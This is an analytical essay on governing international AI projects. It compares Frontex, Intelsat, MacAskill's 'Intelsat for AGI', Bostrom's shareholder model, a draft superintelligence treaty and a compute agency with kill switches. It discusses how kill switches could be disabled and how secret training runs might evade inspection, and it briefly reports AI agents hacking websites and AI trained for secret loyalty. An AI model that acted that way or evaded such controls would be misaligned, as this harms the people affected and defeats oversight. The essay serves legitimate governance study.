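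In a later evaluation that EU Monitor reproduces, the Commission called the oversight of Frontex by the Parliament, the Council of ministers and the Commission itself "clear and effective", though it was partly judging its own work. The outside overseers eventually forced changes, but Hamoudi's case was still open more than three years after Leggeri left.

### Why the governments on the board did so little

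The board had access to the facts and could question the director, dismiss him and press for the suspension of an operation, but it mostly lacked a motive to do so. Governments across Europe wanted fewer people to arrive, and arrivals in the Aegean fell by 85% in 2020. Many migrants who land in Greece hope to travel further north, so other governments benefited when Greece stopped them. A government that accused Greece would also have invited questions about its own border, and the people who suffered could not vote for any of these governments. Members of the 661 Committee protected one another's secrets even though their interests were opposed, whereas most members of Frontex's board wanted the same result.

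Two details favour the supporters of rival oversight. Swedish and Danish crews served as independent witnesses and contradicted Greek accounts of particular incidents, which would not have happened in an all-Greek operation, although their superiors did little with what they reported. Turkey, which had no seat on the board and good reason to embarrass Greece, behaved much as a suspicious rival is supposed to and sent Frontex digital material about incidents at sea. OLAF found that managers failed to act even after learning that vessels Frontex had helped to pay for appeared to be involved in some of these incidents. Turkey's evidence was hardly neutral, but it reached an office that could examine it independently.

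Most of the pressure on Frontex came from reporters, an informant, elected politicians and investigators who did not work for the board. The board reformed the reporting system after the press investigation, and met to discuss Leggeri's future after OLAF had finished its report. Leggeri's resignation is therefore weak evidence that the governments would have acted without outside pressure.

### What another joint body could copy

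Some of these arrangements would work outside the EU. The treaty for an international AI body could create a rights officer whom the director cannot dismiss, and give seconded staff who report abuses the same protection as permanent staff. It could also bar the host state from ordering the body's inspectors away from a site. The Court of Justice's rulings suggest that the body should also have to check that a member's request is lawful before helping to carry it out, and hand over its records whenever someone makes a credible claim of harm.

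OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, would be harder to reproduce for an AI body. It could search Frontex's headquarters because the agency's staff are subject to EU law, and it could investigate them without the board's permission. A treaty could establish a similar investigator, but the governments on the new body's board would define its powers, and Grigorescu found that governments tend to weaken such offices. OLAF's authority also covered only the agency's staff, so it could not discipline the Greek coast guard.

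No international organisation outside the EU has a directly elected parliament with power over its budget comparable to the European Parliament's. The usual substitute is an assembly of members of national parliaments, like the one at the Council of Europe that appointed Dick Marty to investigate the CIA's prisons. Members of such an assembly could question the director of an AI body, and a treaty could let them vote on its accounts. They would probably be less independent of their governments than members of the European Parliament, and delegates from an authoritarian country would not be independent at all.

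The courts depend most on the EU's legal order. National judges usually follow the Court of Justice's rulings on EU law, although top courts in Germany, Denmark and Poland have sometimes refused. The treaties also let individuals sue EU institutions for damages without asking a government first. The United States and China do not even accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, which hears only disputes between states. They would be unlikely to let foreign citizens sue a body that held their most sensitive technology.

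Reporters would also have less evidence about an AI body. They could investigate pushbacks from outside because ships and aircraft broadcast their positions, migrants filmed events and survivors could describe them. Work inside a guarded data centre leaves few public traces, and a person harmed by an AI system might never learn that the body was involved.

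## Intelsat and the plan to copy it for AGI

No government on Frontex's board can outvote all the others. An AGI project that included the United States would probably be different, because the US leads in AI and could demand control as a condition of joining. Its allies would then have to restrain a member stronger than all of them together. They faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when they joined the US in founding the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat) to build and own a worldwide communications satellite system. William MacAskill modelled his plan for an international AGI project on Intelsat.

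### Why the United States shared its satellites

The United States could have built the system alone, since it had the technology and the money. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, explains why it chose not to. The Soviet Union was ahead in the space race, and President John F. Kennedy wanted a quick success that would also win over developing countries. The telephone company AT&T, left to itself, would probably have built a system for the profitable traffic between rich countries. In 1962 Congress set up the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company with fifteen directors, three of them chosen by the president, and told it to work with other countries.

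Those countries had little bargaining power. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they negotiated as a group. The U.S. State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) shows that 22 of them invited the US and Canada to talks in Rome that February. The US insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to Europe. In the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*, US diplomats report explaining to Soviet officials why it was "inevitable" that the country that pioneered the technology should have the main influence in the organisation's early years.

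The negotiators settled on a temporary agreement, which opened for signature in August 1964. The US got favourable terms at first, and the Europeans got a promise to negotiate permanent ones later. Everyone expected the American lead in technology to have shrunk by then.

### The voting rules of 1964

Each member's share of the votes matched its share of the costs, which the founders based on estimates of international telephone traffic. The annex to *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gives the United States 61%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, Canada 3.75%, Australia 2.75% and Japan 2%. Countries that joined later could take up to 17% of the votes between them, and every founder's share would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore fall no lower than about 50.6%.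 Forethought's report gives the starting share as 60.1%, probably because someone swapped two digits in 61.0%. At 60.1%, the American share could have fallen just below half.

The committee that ran Intelsat tried to reach unanimous decisions. If it couldn't, a simple majority was enough for ordinary matters, so the US could decide them alone. For fourteen kinds of decision, the US also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. These included decisions on the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches, charges to users and COMSAT's fee for managing the system.

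Suppose the US wanted to give a large contract to an American manufacturer, and Canada, Australia and Japan agreed. The US needed the support of other members with 12.5% of the votes, and these three had 8.5%. Britain, France or West Germany could each supply the missing 4%, as could a few smaller European countries together. If the Europeans all refused, the proposal failed. But for decisions on the type of satellite, the budget, contracts and launches for the first global system, the requirement fell to 8.5% after sixty days. Canada, Australia and Japan could meet that without Europe, so Europe could delay these decisions for two months but could not block them.

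At least at first, a united Europe could block the other ten kinds of decision indefinitely, but its position would have weakened as new members joined. If newcomers had taken their full 17%, members other than the US and the European founders would have held about 24% of the votes. The US could then have got the 12.5% it needed without any of the European founders.

According to Forethought's report, the members made most decisions unanimously in practice. That could mean the US adjusted its proposals to suit its allies, or that the allies saw no point in voting against a majority they couldn't defeat.

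The agreement gave members stronger rights to information. COMSAT cast the American votes and also managed the system, so the US was supervising itself. But COMSAT had to give any member of Intelsat's committee the information they needed to do their job, and members could inspect its accounts. One government could request information without the others' consent, whereas any member of the UN's 661 Committee could block an inquiry into Iraq's smuggling.

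The United States also had leverage outside the committee, because its allies needed its rockets. In 1965 the US government banned communications satellites that did not belong to Intelsat from being launched from American territory, and Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979. In December 1970 COMSAT wrote to the State Department with concerns about launching regional satellites for other countries, as the reply, Johnson's *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs*, shows.

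### What the allies gained in 1973

The permanent agreement, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), took effect in February 1973. It created an assembly in which every member state had one vote and could bring complaints. A board of about twenty governors made the main business decisions, and their votes depended on how much each member used the system. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and any excess was split equally among the others.

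If the governors could not agree unanimously, a substantive proposal needed the support of either at least four governors who together held two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, however few votes they had. The US had 40% of the votes, so it could prevent a two-thirds majority on its own, but it needed three other governors on its side to be sure of blocking a proposal.

COMSAT gave up management of the system by 1979. The US had wanted to keep banning separate satellite systems, but it also had to accept a procedure that let members set them up.

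This is good evidence that allies can restrain a dominant member, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The US had agreed in advance to renegotiate and expected to lose influence. It had already made the early choices it cared most about, especially the type of satellite. It also needed other countries to build ground stations and to reserve radio frequencies for satellites.

The stakes were also lower than they would be for AGI. Intelsat carried telephone calls and television, while armed forces set up their own classified satellites. Nobody could have used Intelsat to take over a government, so its members never had to catch a partner secretly trying to. Even so, American rules on exporting military technology made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from US military systems.

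### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's plan gives the US 52% of the shares and the eight other founding countries 15% between them. It reserves another 10% for countries that stay outside but stop training the most advanced models. It sells the remaining 23% in stages to companies and other governments, but only governments can vote.

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the US would decide them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Those decisions include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights (the trained numbers that make it work), and what goals and limits to build into it. The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the technical work, much as COMSAT hired manufacturers, and the members would stop training frontier models for AI research anywhere else.

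Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over only a small number of decisions. The US would run the project from day to day, which should make the plan easier for Washington to accept and less bureaucratic. The allies' power would also depend almost entirely on the rules for major decisions.

### Counting the votes

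MacAskill doesn't explain whether the shares that companies buy drop out of the total used for the two-thirds majority, or whether the 10% reserved for non-members carries votes. The table shows the results in percentage points of the project's equity.

| Shares that count | Total | Two thirds of the total | Votes the US needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shares, including those that carry no votes | 100 | 66.7 | 14.7 |
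| Founders' shares and the 23% for sale, if governments buy it all | 90 | 60 | 8 |
| Founders' shares and the reserved 10%, if companies buy the 23% | 77 | 51.3 | None |
| Founders' shares only | 67 | 44.7 | None |

If all shares count, the US and its eight allies together have 67%, just over two thirds. If companies then bought everything for sale and the reserved shares carried no votes, a single ally with more than a third of a percentage point could block a major decision. But if company shares don't count, the US may have two thirds alone, with 52 votes out of 77. It may also have two thirds alone before the project has sold any shares, which is probably when the project would choose the company to build AGI.

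A rival government could change this by buying shares. Suppose the reserved shares carry no votes and China, which MacAskill would encourage to join, buys 20% while companies buy 3%. There would then be 87 votes in total, and a two-thirds majority would take 58, which is 6 more than the US holds. Even if China opposed everything, its shares would make the allies' votes matter.

In most of these cases, however, the allies' real protection is the rule that six founders must agree. The US needs five of its eight allies, so any four can block a major decision. The US and its intelligence partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) could not pass one by themselves, and the other four founders (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) could together block one. This is useful because the intelligence partners cooperate closely and may be slow to suspect each other.

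The six-founder rule appears only in the main text of MacAskill's note. The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix to the plan requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions. The draft is a rough attempt to spell out the same proposal, so the omission is probably an oversight, but it would matter a great deal in a real treaty. Amending the treaty is itself a major decision, so if the US held two thirds of the votes, it could rewrite the rules without any ally's consent.

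### Blocking decisions and demanding answers

Four allies that refuse to deploy a model exercise a check in Grant and Keohane's sense, because they prevent an act before it happens. To hold the project to account, they would also need to find out what it had done and punish misconduct. MacAskill's plan gives them much less power to do this.

The other shareholders together would hold at most 48% of the equity, so they could never pass anything the US opposes. The draft treaty leaves the budget, the appointment or dismissal of managers, and the opening of an investigation off its list of major decisions, so a simple majority would decide them, and the US would have one. Intelsat, by contrast, gave allies a say over budgets and the manager's fee as early as 1964, and after 1973 a nearly united board could overrule the US.

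The draft also has no equivalent of COMSAT's duty to answer any committee member's request for information. It provides no way to settle disputes between members, whereas Intelsat's founders committed to creating an impartial tribunal. These gaps would be fairly easy to fill. The treaty could let any founder inspect the project's records and commission tests of its models, and could make the budget a major decision. Washington might object, but Intelsat is a precedent for part of this.

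An ally could also leave, but it would give up members' right to buy the most advanced AI chips. If it then trained frontier models without the project's permission, it would lose its good standing, and the members would cut it out of all AI-related trade. Deciding who is in good standing counts as a major decision. Without the six-founder rule, the US might be able to make that decision about a departing ally by itself.

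Countries outside the project would have even less power. Under MacAskill's proposal, the project would promise to share profits with those in good standing and not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. But enforcing the project's agreements is also a major decision for its members, so a country that believed the members had broken a promise would have to ask them to enforce it.

The arrangements would be temporary, as Intelsat's first ones were. The members would negotiate permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Intelsat's European members gained from waiting because the American lead was likely to shrink. The American lead in AGI might grow instead, especially if AI speeds up AI research, which could leave the allies with less bargaining power than when they started. Forethought's Intelsat report acknowledges that the US may be less willing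 to give up later influence in that case.

### Kill switches, split weights and the host state

MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the project's computing power would be in the US and half in other founding countries. Every data centre would have a kill switch that the leaders of all the founding countries could use. The project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed. Of these safeguards, the draft treaty includes only the division of computing power.

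He does not specify whether one government could use a kill switch alone. If it could, each ally would have a much stronger veto over the whole project than its votes provide, and could use it to win an unrelated argument. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests a way to share the power. Each country holds a cryptographic key, which it uses to send regular signed messages to the data centres, and they keep running only while enough messages arrive. If nine countries had keys and the data centres needed messages from four of them, at least six countries would have to stop sending messages to shut the data centres down.

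A kill switch would be useful only while the host state could not disable it. American soldiers or engineers who controlled a building might have time to replace the hardware that checked the messages. A shutdown would also not affect weights that someone had already copied, or privately owned chips elsewhere in the US.

Splitting the weights has a similar limitation. It mainly protects stored copies, because ordinary chips need the decrypted weights to train or run a model. The allies would also have to trust the hardware that held the weights while the model was running. MacAskill proposes the measure only "if technically feasible".

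The US could exclude its allies from the project without using soldiers, because it has legal power over companies on its territory. Bostrom points out that the US already controls defence contractors by vetting their staff, limiting what they can share with foreigners and compelling them to put government orders first. If an American company built the project's models, the US could use similar powers over that company. A treaty could forbid this, but American courts and officials would have to apply the treaty.

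The US used this kind of power twice in 2026. It suspended foreigners' access to some models made by Anthropic, one of the companies that MacAskill names as a possible contractor. It also blocked British pre-release testing until October, although Britain is one of its closest allies and would be a founder under MacAskill's plan. Both disputes arose outside any joint project, and a project treaty might have given Britain the right to object. But MacAskill's draft does not guarantee foreign staff access to the models or give founders the right to test them. Without access, an ally would have to vote on deploying a model it knew only from American descriptions.

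The allies have some legal and physical power. Bostrom notes that they could seize the data centres on their territory as a last resort. The Netherlands could also withhold chipmaking machines that no other country can currently supply. Threats like these might persuade the US to join the project, and MacAskill thinks they may not have to be very credible because the US would give up so little by joining.

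The allies' leverage over the US would weaken over time. Forethought's Intelsat report warns that the US might depend less on its allies once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. It also calls TSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, irreplaceable for now, but MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join.

### Hadshar and Davidson's doubts

Voting rules and kill switches matter only if Western countries should combine their AGI projects. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, concludes that combining them would probably do more harm than good, although they are very uncertain. Their main concern is that it would concentrate power.

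They argue that competing companies restrain each other. A company has the experts to recognise misconduct by a rival and a commercial reason to expose it. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best systems widely, which gives other people powerful tools. With a single project, fewer outsiders could notice if someone had trained its AI to be secretly loyal to one person. The project would also work more closely with the US government, so the two would be less independent of each other.

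Designers could require a single project to sell access to its models or to accept outside oversight. Hadshar and Davidson reply that the project could abandon these rules more easily than it could escape competition, because its survival would not depend on them. They say they have seen no plan that seems nearly robust enough, and ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks and balances.

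Allied governments are a partial answer, because they would have votes, data centres and a reason to complain. MacAskill's plan also calls for limits on the AI's goals so that it is not loyal to any one country or person. But the plan would make it harder for the allies to check this. Members could not train a model using more than 10<sup>27</sup> calculations without the project's approval, and would have to accept oversight to ensure that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. This rule would remove the rival companies that Hadshar and Davidson rely on, and could leave allied scientists with little experience of comparable systems. The IAEA's inspectors, by contrast, could expose the forged Niger documents because they had their own experts.

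The case for a single project is that it could pause, which companies in a race might not dare to do. MacAskill believes that even a few months' pause could be hugely valuable if AI began improving very quickly. A single project might also be easier to protect from theft. Hadshar and Davidson think the government could instead regulate the race between companies and help secure several projects. They expect that combining the projects might provoke China to go faster and try harder to steal the results.

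Much of this disagreement depends on whether losing control of AI or concentrating power seems the greater danger. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%, lower than many others do. Someone who thought it much more likely would have a stronger reason to accept concentrated power in exchange for time. Hadshar and Davidson also acknowledge that governments might regulate competing companies badly, or might fail to protect several projects from spies.

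Their alternatives fall between a single project and many separate ones. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies that would adapt and sell them. Or several companies could build their own models but need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable one. Either arrangement would leave more experts outside the central body who could question its decisions.

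### Bostrom's shareholders

Bostrom doubts that governments could set up a new international organisation quickly enough, or that it would work as fast as a company. He would let one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares to investors around the world. Foreign governments could buy shares too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Some shares might carry a thousand votes each and others one, and the company could reserve the thousand-vote shares for citizens of countries that accepted common rules on AI.

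Foreign shareholders would have a financial reason to watch the company, and rich and influential Americans would have a financial reason to oppose their own government seizing it. Bostrom suggests that long-established property law may be more reliable than a scheme designed for AGI, though he says a formal treaty could be more trustworthy in some ways. He adds many of the same safeguards as MacAskill, including data centres abroad and shared kill switches.

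Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer than a national project. The US has about 4.2% of the world's people. If they owned an AGI project equally and nobody else had a share, the Gini coefficient of its ownership (0 is perfect equality and 1 is complete inequality) would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. But the poorest people own no shares and would have no say under either arrangement. Bostrom admits this and suggests that governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf.

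Grant and Keohane's warning that shareholders may ignore harm to outsiders would apply to an AGI company too. But in other ways, the public could hold an ordinary company to account more easily than an international body. The company would have no treaty immunity, so people it harmed could sue it, and if it were listed, it would have to publish information about its business. Bostrom notes that if its charter committed it to a public benefit, foreign governments could sue in American courts when it neglected that duty.

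Some of his other proposals would reduce these advantages. He expects AI companies to resist a stock market listing, partly because of the scrutiny it brings, and suggests that regulators could waive some rules or that a company could list in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda, where it would have to disclose less. He also wants the US to promise not to nationalise the company. That would reassure foreign investors, but American voters would lose a way to act against a company that had become too powerful.

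The host state would keep most of its other powers. Bostrom accepts that the US could still block the company's products or restrict their sale abroad on security grounds, so foreign shareholders might own part of an AGI they were not allowed to use. He thinks China and other rivals might therefore continue their own projects even if they held shares in the American one.

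## Plans for an AI agency governed by rival powers

MacAskill and Bostrom would give China, at most, a minority share in an American-led project. Other writers start from the rivalry between the two countries and would put both governments in charge of a body that restricts AI. The two governments would then have a reason to watch each other that allies often lack.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for such a body, with fifteen articles and a commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They think superintelligence could kill everyone and want governments to stop its development, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. They concede that governments don't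 yet have the political will for this and offer the text as an illustration.

### Who decides under the draft treaty

The draft bans anyone from training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, slightly less than developers used for some of the leading models of 2025. Training with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> calculations needs approval, and smaller runs do not. To make these limits enforceable, members would put any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in declared data centres. Members would also ban research that makes training much more efficient.

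A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work. Its staff would track chips from the factory onwards, monitor the data centres and keep a list of permitted training methods. Its head, the Director-General, would answer to an Executive Council, which would initially have two members, the United States and China. The Council would set policy and the budget, appoint the Director-General and approve inspections of suspicious sites. It could act only by consensus, and each member could veto any decision of the technical body.

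These vetoes work well against risky proposals. If Washington wanted to raise the limit on training, Beijing could refuse. Inspectors from both countries would also have to approve each medium-sized training run in writing, at the data centre, so either country could stop it. But a member could also use its veto to protect itself. If the technical body saw worrying behaviour in a model in California and ordered a pause, the American government could cancel the order.

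The Director-General would have some protection from the two rival powers because neither could dismiss her on its own for an unwelcome finding. Either could, however, deny her a second four-year term.

Other countries would have much less influence. They would have no vote unless the Council admitted them, and the Council could amend the treaty without their consent. Only Council members would pay for the regular budget, so the rest could not threaten to withhold money. A country that left would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Two governments would therefore hold almost all the power over votes, money and withdrawal that is supposed to make governments strong overseers.

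### Can a state veto an inspection of itself?

Declared data centres would have constant monitoring. Under the draft, any member with credible information about dangerous AI work at an undeclared site can request a "challenge inspection". The Council must approve each one by consensus, and no clause makes an accused member abstain. The United States and China, the two Council members, could therefore each veto inspections of their own territory, but Japan would have to open a site within 24 hours if both agreed to inspect it.

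Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. They quote its clause giving every member the right to request an inspection, but not its rule that the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote against it because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft AI treaty |
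|---|---|---|
| Who can request an inspection | Any member | Any member |
| Votes needed | 31 of the Council's 41 members can stop it, within 12 hours | The United States and China must both approve it |
| If the Council does nothing | The inspection goes ahead | No inspection takes place |
| Whether the accused state votes | No, and neither does the accuser | Yes, if it sits on the Council |
| Who chooses the inspectors | The organisation's director, from a list; a state can reject names in advance but not after notice of an inspection | The accuser and the accused must both approve the team |
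| Deadline for access to the site | 108 hours after the team reaches the country | 24 hours after the Council calls for the inspection |
| Yearly limit | None | 20 in each country |

To use the chemical weapons rule, the AI treaty would need a Council of more than two members, because the accuser and the accused would both have to abstain, leaving nobody to vote. With nine members, for example, a three-quarters majority would be seven votes, so all seven governments outside the dispute would have to agree to stop an inspection.

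The drafters justify the veto by arguing that no agreement will work without both powers, and neither will join if its rival can search its most secret buildings. This fear is reasonable, since the United States used UN inspectors' equipment in Iraq to spy. Yet the United States and China both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives them no veto over inspections, although the American law that implements it allows the president to refuse an inspection that he thinks threatens national security.

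A strong right to inspect also helps only if governments use it. In the convention's first 25 years, no government requested a challenge inspection. A government that accuses another has to reveal some of its intelligence, risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and can expect the other to request an inspection of it in return.

### One suspected secret training run

Suppose American analysts suspect that a building in China holds 1,000 undeclared chips, each as powerful as an H100. The drafters calculate that 16 such chips would need about two years to reach the banned level of 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, so 1,000 would need about 12 days.

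The analysts would be unlikely to notice in time. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips but are unsure about one with 1,000. The best clue might come from an engineer on the site. The draft voids any contract that forbids her to report a violation, and obliges members to offer her asylum. But it also requires the technical body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to Washington and Beijing. Even if the staff kept her name secret, the Chinese government would see the accusation and might work out who had made it, so she would be safer going straight to another government.

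Washington could then raise its concern with Beijing, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. Washington could also ask for an inspection at once. If it waited for the explanation and China then agreed immediately, inspectors could enter on about the sixth day, with the training half finished. The same run on 10,000 chips would have taken little more than a day. A late inspection could still find the chips and perhaps the finished model, unless someone had moved them.

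China could block the inspection by withholding its consent. The Council could not formally find a violation either, because that also appears to need consensus. Supporters of the draft could reply that a refusal would look like evidence of guilt. The United States could still act without anyone's approval. The draft lets a member take "Protective Actions", which range from sabotage by hackers to air strikes, if it has credible evidence that another member is building superintelligence. Except in an emergency, it should first try measures such as sanctions.

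The draft makes this threat more like accountability than ordinary coercion, because all members accept the same limits in advance and agree not to treat a justified strike as aggression. But the strike would still be an attack by one nuclear power on another. The Council would review afterwards whether it had been necessary and proportionate, and the United States, as a member, could presumably block any criticism. An inspection is a far less drastic way to find out whether a suspicion is correct, but the accused country can block the inspection.

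Nobody would have to announce the request or China's refusal, so the public might learn nothing until the attack. The Director-General could publish details if she thought it necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction, but China might try to veto her decision. The United States could release its own evidence, but outsiders would have to judge it without an inspector's report. Under the draft, only a government that takes a Protective Action must explain itself publicly, by naming its targets and stating what would make it stop.

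If the suspicious building were in Nevada, American reporters and members of Congress could ask questions too. But the draft protects people who report to the coalition or to a member government, so an engineer who told a newspaper might get no protection.

### When both powers want it hidden

Suppose that the American and Chinese governments have each secretly trained a model above the limit to help their police identify political opponents, and each has discovered the other's project. Neither complains, because the accused government would respond by exposing the accuser's project. The members of the 661 Committee kept quiet about Iraq's kickbacks for similar reasons.

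The two governments might not need to break the treaty. The technical body can authorise training above the limit for activities that the Director-General considers safe, unless a Council member objects. Only the two governments can appoint or dismiss her, so they could agree to replace her if she refused to help.

Staff at the data centres might notice, or a third government might. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan supply the chip industry and could spot discrepancies in the figures. A member government could demand an explanation from Washington within five days, but Washington would be the government under suspicion. It could also request an inspection, but the Council could refuse, and the draft provides no court or wider assembly to appeal to. Legally, the third government could launch its own Protective Action, but no small country would bomb a data centre in the United States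 or China.

The most promising route would be for an engineer to take her evidence to a smaller government, such as Norway's, which would have to protect her and could publish it. The Director-General's power to inform the public would help less, because it covers information that might prevent human extinction, and a model for tracking dissidents could ruin many lives without threatening anyone else's survival. If the police used a model that existed before the treaty, they might not be violating the treaty.

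This case matters most for citizens, and two suspicious governments handle it no better than one, because the draft's safeguards depend on at least one of them wanting to object. Scher and colleagues accept that the monitoring they propose could help authoritarian governments, but argue that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. That may be true, and it is a good reason to want some treaty, but it does not explain why the other members should have no vote on inspections.

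### A compute agency with many off switches

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, would spread the power to stop a project much more widely. Governments would set up an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources and gather most of the world's advanced chips at a few sites under its supervision. The agency would develop the most capable AI there and let members use it for approved purposes. Agency staff would monitor everything that passed between the AI systems and the outside world.

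The agency could punish a member in steps, cutting off its access first to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power. Harsher penalties would require more votes. Member governments would also have remote switches to shut down the chips, including the agency's own, and roughly 30% of members acting together could use them. The sites would be far from cities so that, as a last resort, a single government could bomb one without killing many people.

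With 40 members, 12 could switch off a project. In the first of the two cases above, the United States would have to convince 11 other governments, and China would have no veto. In the second, Washington and Beijing could not protect their bargain if 12 of the other 38 members learned of it and were willing to act. The proposal's low threshold makes collusion difficult, because at least 29 members would have to refrain from acting. If half the members had to agree to switch off a project, 21 members could protect a dangerous one.

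The low threshold also makes blackmail easier, as giving one ally a kill switch would under MacAskill's plan. The proposal's supporters might raise the threshold to prevent this, but every increase would make it easier for a majority to shield its own misconduct. The host state might also disable the switches, as it could under MacAskill's plan, and chips made before the switches existed would not have them.

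The monitoring itself would be dangerous. If a few sites ran most advanced AI and staff could see every exchange, the agency would hold a record of most of what people and governments had asked these systems. Member governments would want that record for their own purposes, and a government that read it might have little reason to stop the others from reading it too.

The proposal does include one check from outside the governments. It takes its early structure from the European Coal and Steel Community, which six West European countries founded in the early 1950s to manage two industries they needed for war. The community had a strong executive, the High Authority, but an assembly of members of national parliaments could dismiss it, and companies could sue it in a court that later became the European Court of Justice. An assembly like this could ask why somebody built a model, a question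 that a switch does not address. But all six founders were democracies, unlike China.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

No government has accepted anything close to either plan. The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy officials who wanted the United States to lift its restrictions on chip exports.

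During President Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to establish an AI dialogue between their governments, two years after the previous attempt, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel drew on his experience as an American diplomat to warn that earlier talks had turned into exchanges of grievances or collapsed over unrelated disputes.

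At their next summit, in Washington that September, the two leaders confirmed the dialogue and added a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are nearly identical except that the White House refers to "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

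The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, admitted in 2026 that its AI agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche asking how either power could assure the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The channel would at least let officials explain what had happened.

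But the channel gives neither government any power to check the explanation, so each learns from it only what the other chooses to report. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who will answer at each end. Governments faced the same problem with nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government admitted it publicly only after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. Later that year, governments agreed on a convention that requires members to notify each other of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. A failure inside an AI laboratory would not release fallout that other countries could detect.

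Trump and Xi were supposed to settle the details at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Sharing methods would not necessarily show either government which of the other's models failed.

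After the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this did not appear in any written statement. Without a text, neither side can accuse the other of breaking an agreed standard, and neither could inspect the other's command systems anyway. Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

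Smaller countries want more than a hotline, and in 2026 Finland, Norway and more than 20 other states called for an international AI agency. The call gives nobody the right to enter a data centre, and an agency without the United States and China could not inspect the companies that build most of the leading models in their home countries. But governments like these could supply a group of voters with no superintelligence project of their own to hide, which the draft treaty's Council lacks. Even without American or Chinese consent, an agency could use its members' own laws to inspect the large data centres that foreign companies own in Finland and Norway.

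### A public registry of incidents

All these arrangements, apart from the smaller states' call, would send information mainly from one government to another. In an October 2026 open letter, a group of scientists proposed adding a public registry of AI incidents. Anyone could then see what had gone wrong, and a legislator without a security clearance could question her own government about it.

A registry would work best where outsiders can see the harm. That October, security researchers reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese technology company Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent acknowledged some unintended browsing but said it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting. Khaleej Times, which gives this example, also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, who thinks Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might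 hurt their reputation". A public registry could record both the researchers' claim and the company's answer, whereas a government hotline might never receive either.

Companies would have the same reason to leave their failures out of the registry. An honest laboratory with good monitoring might report 50 incidents and a careless one none, and readers could easily conclude that the careless one was safer. Mandatory reporting with penalties for concealment would reduce this problem only where a government enforced it. Military and intelligence agencies would almost certainly demand an exemption, so the registry would miss the projects that most worry critics of secret oversight.

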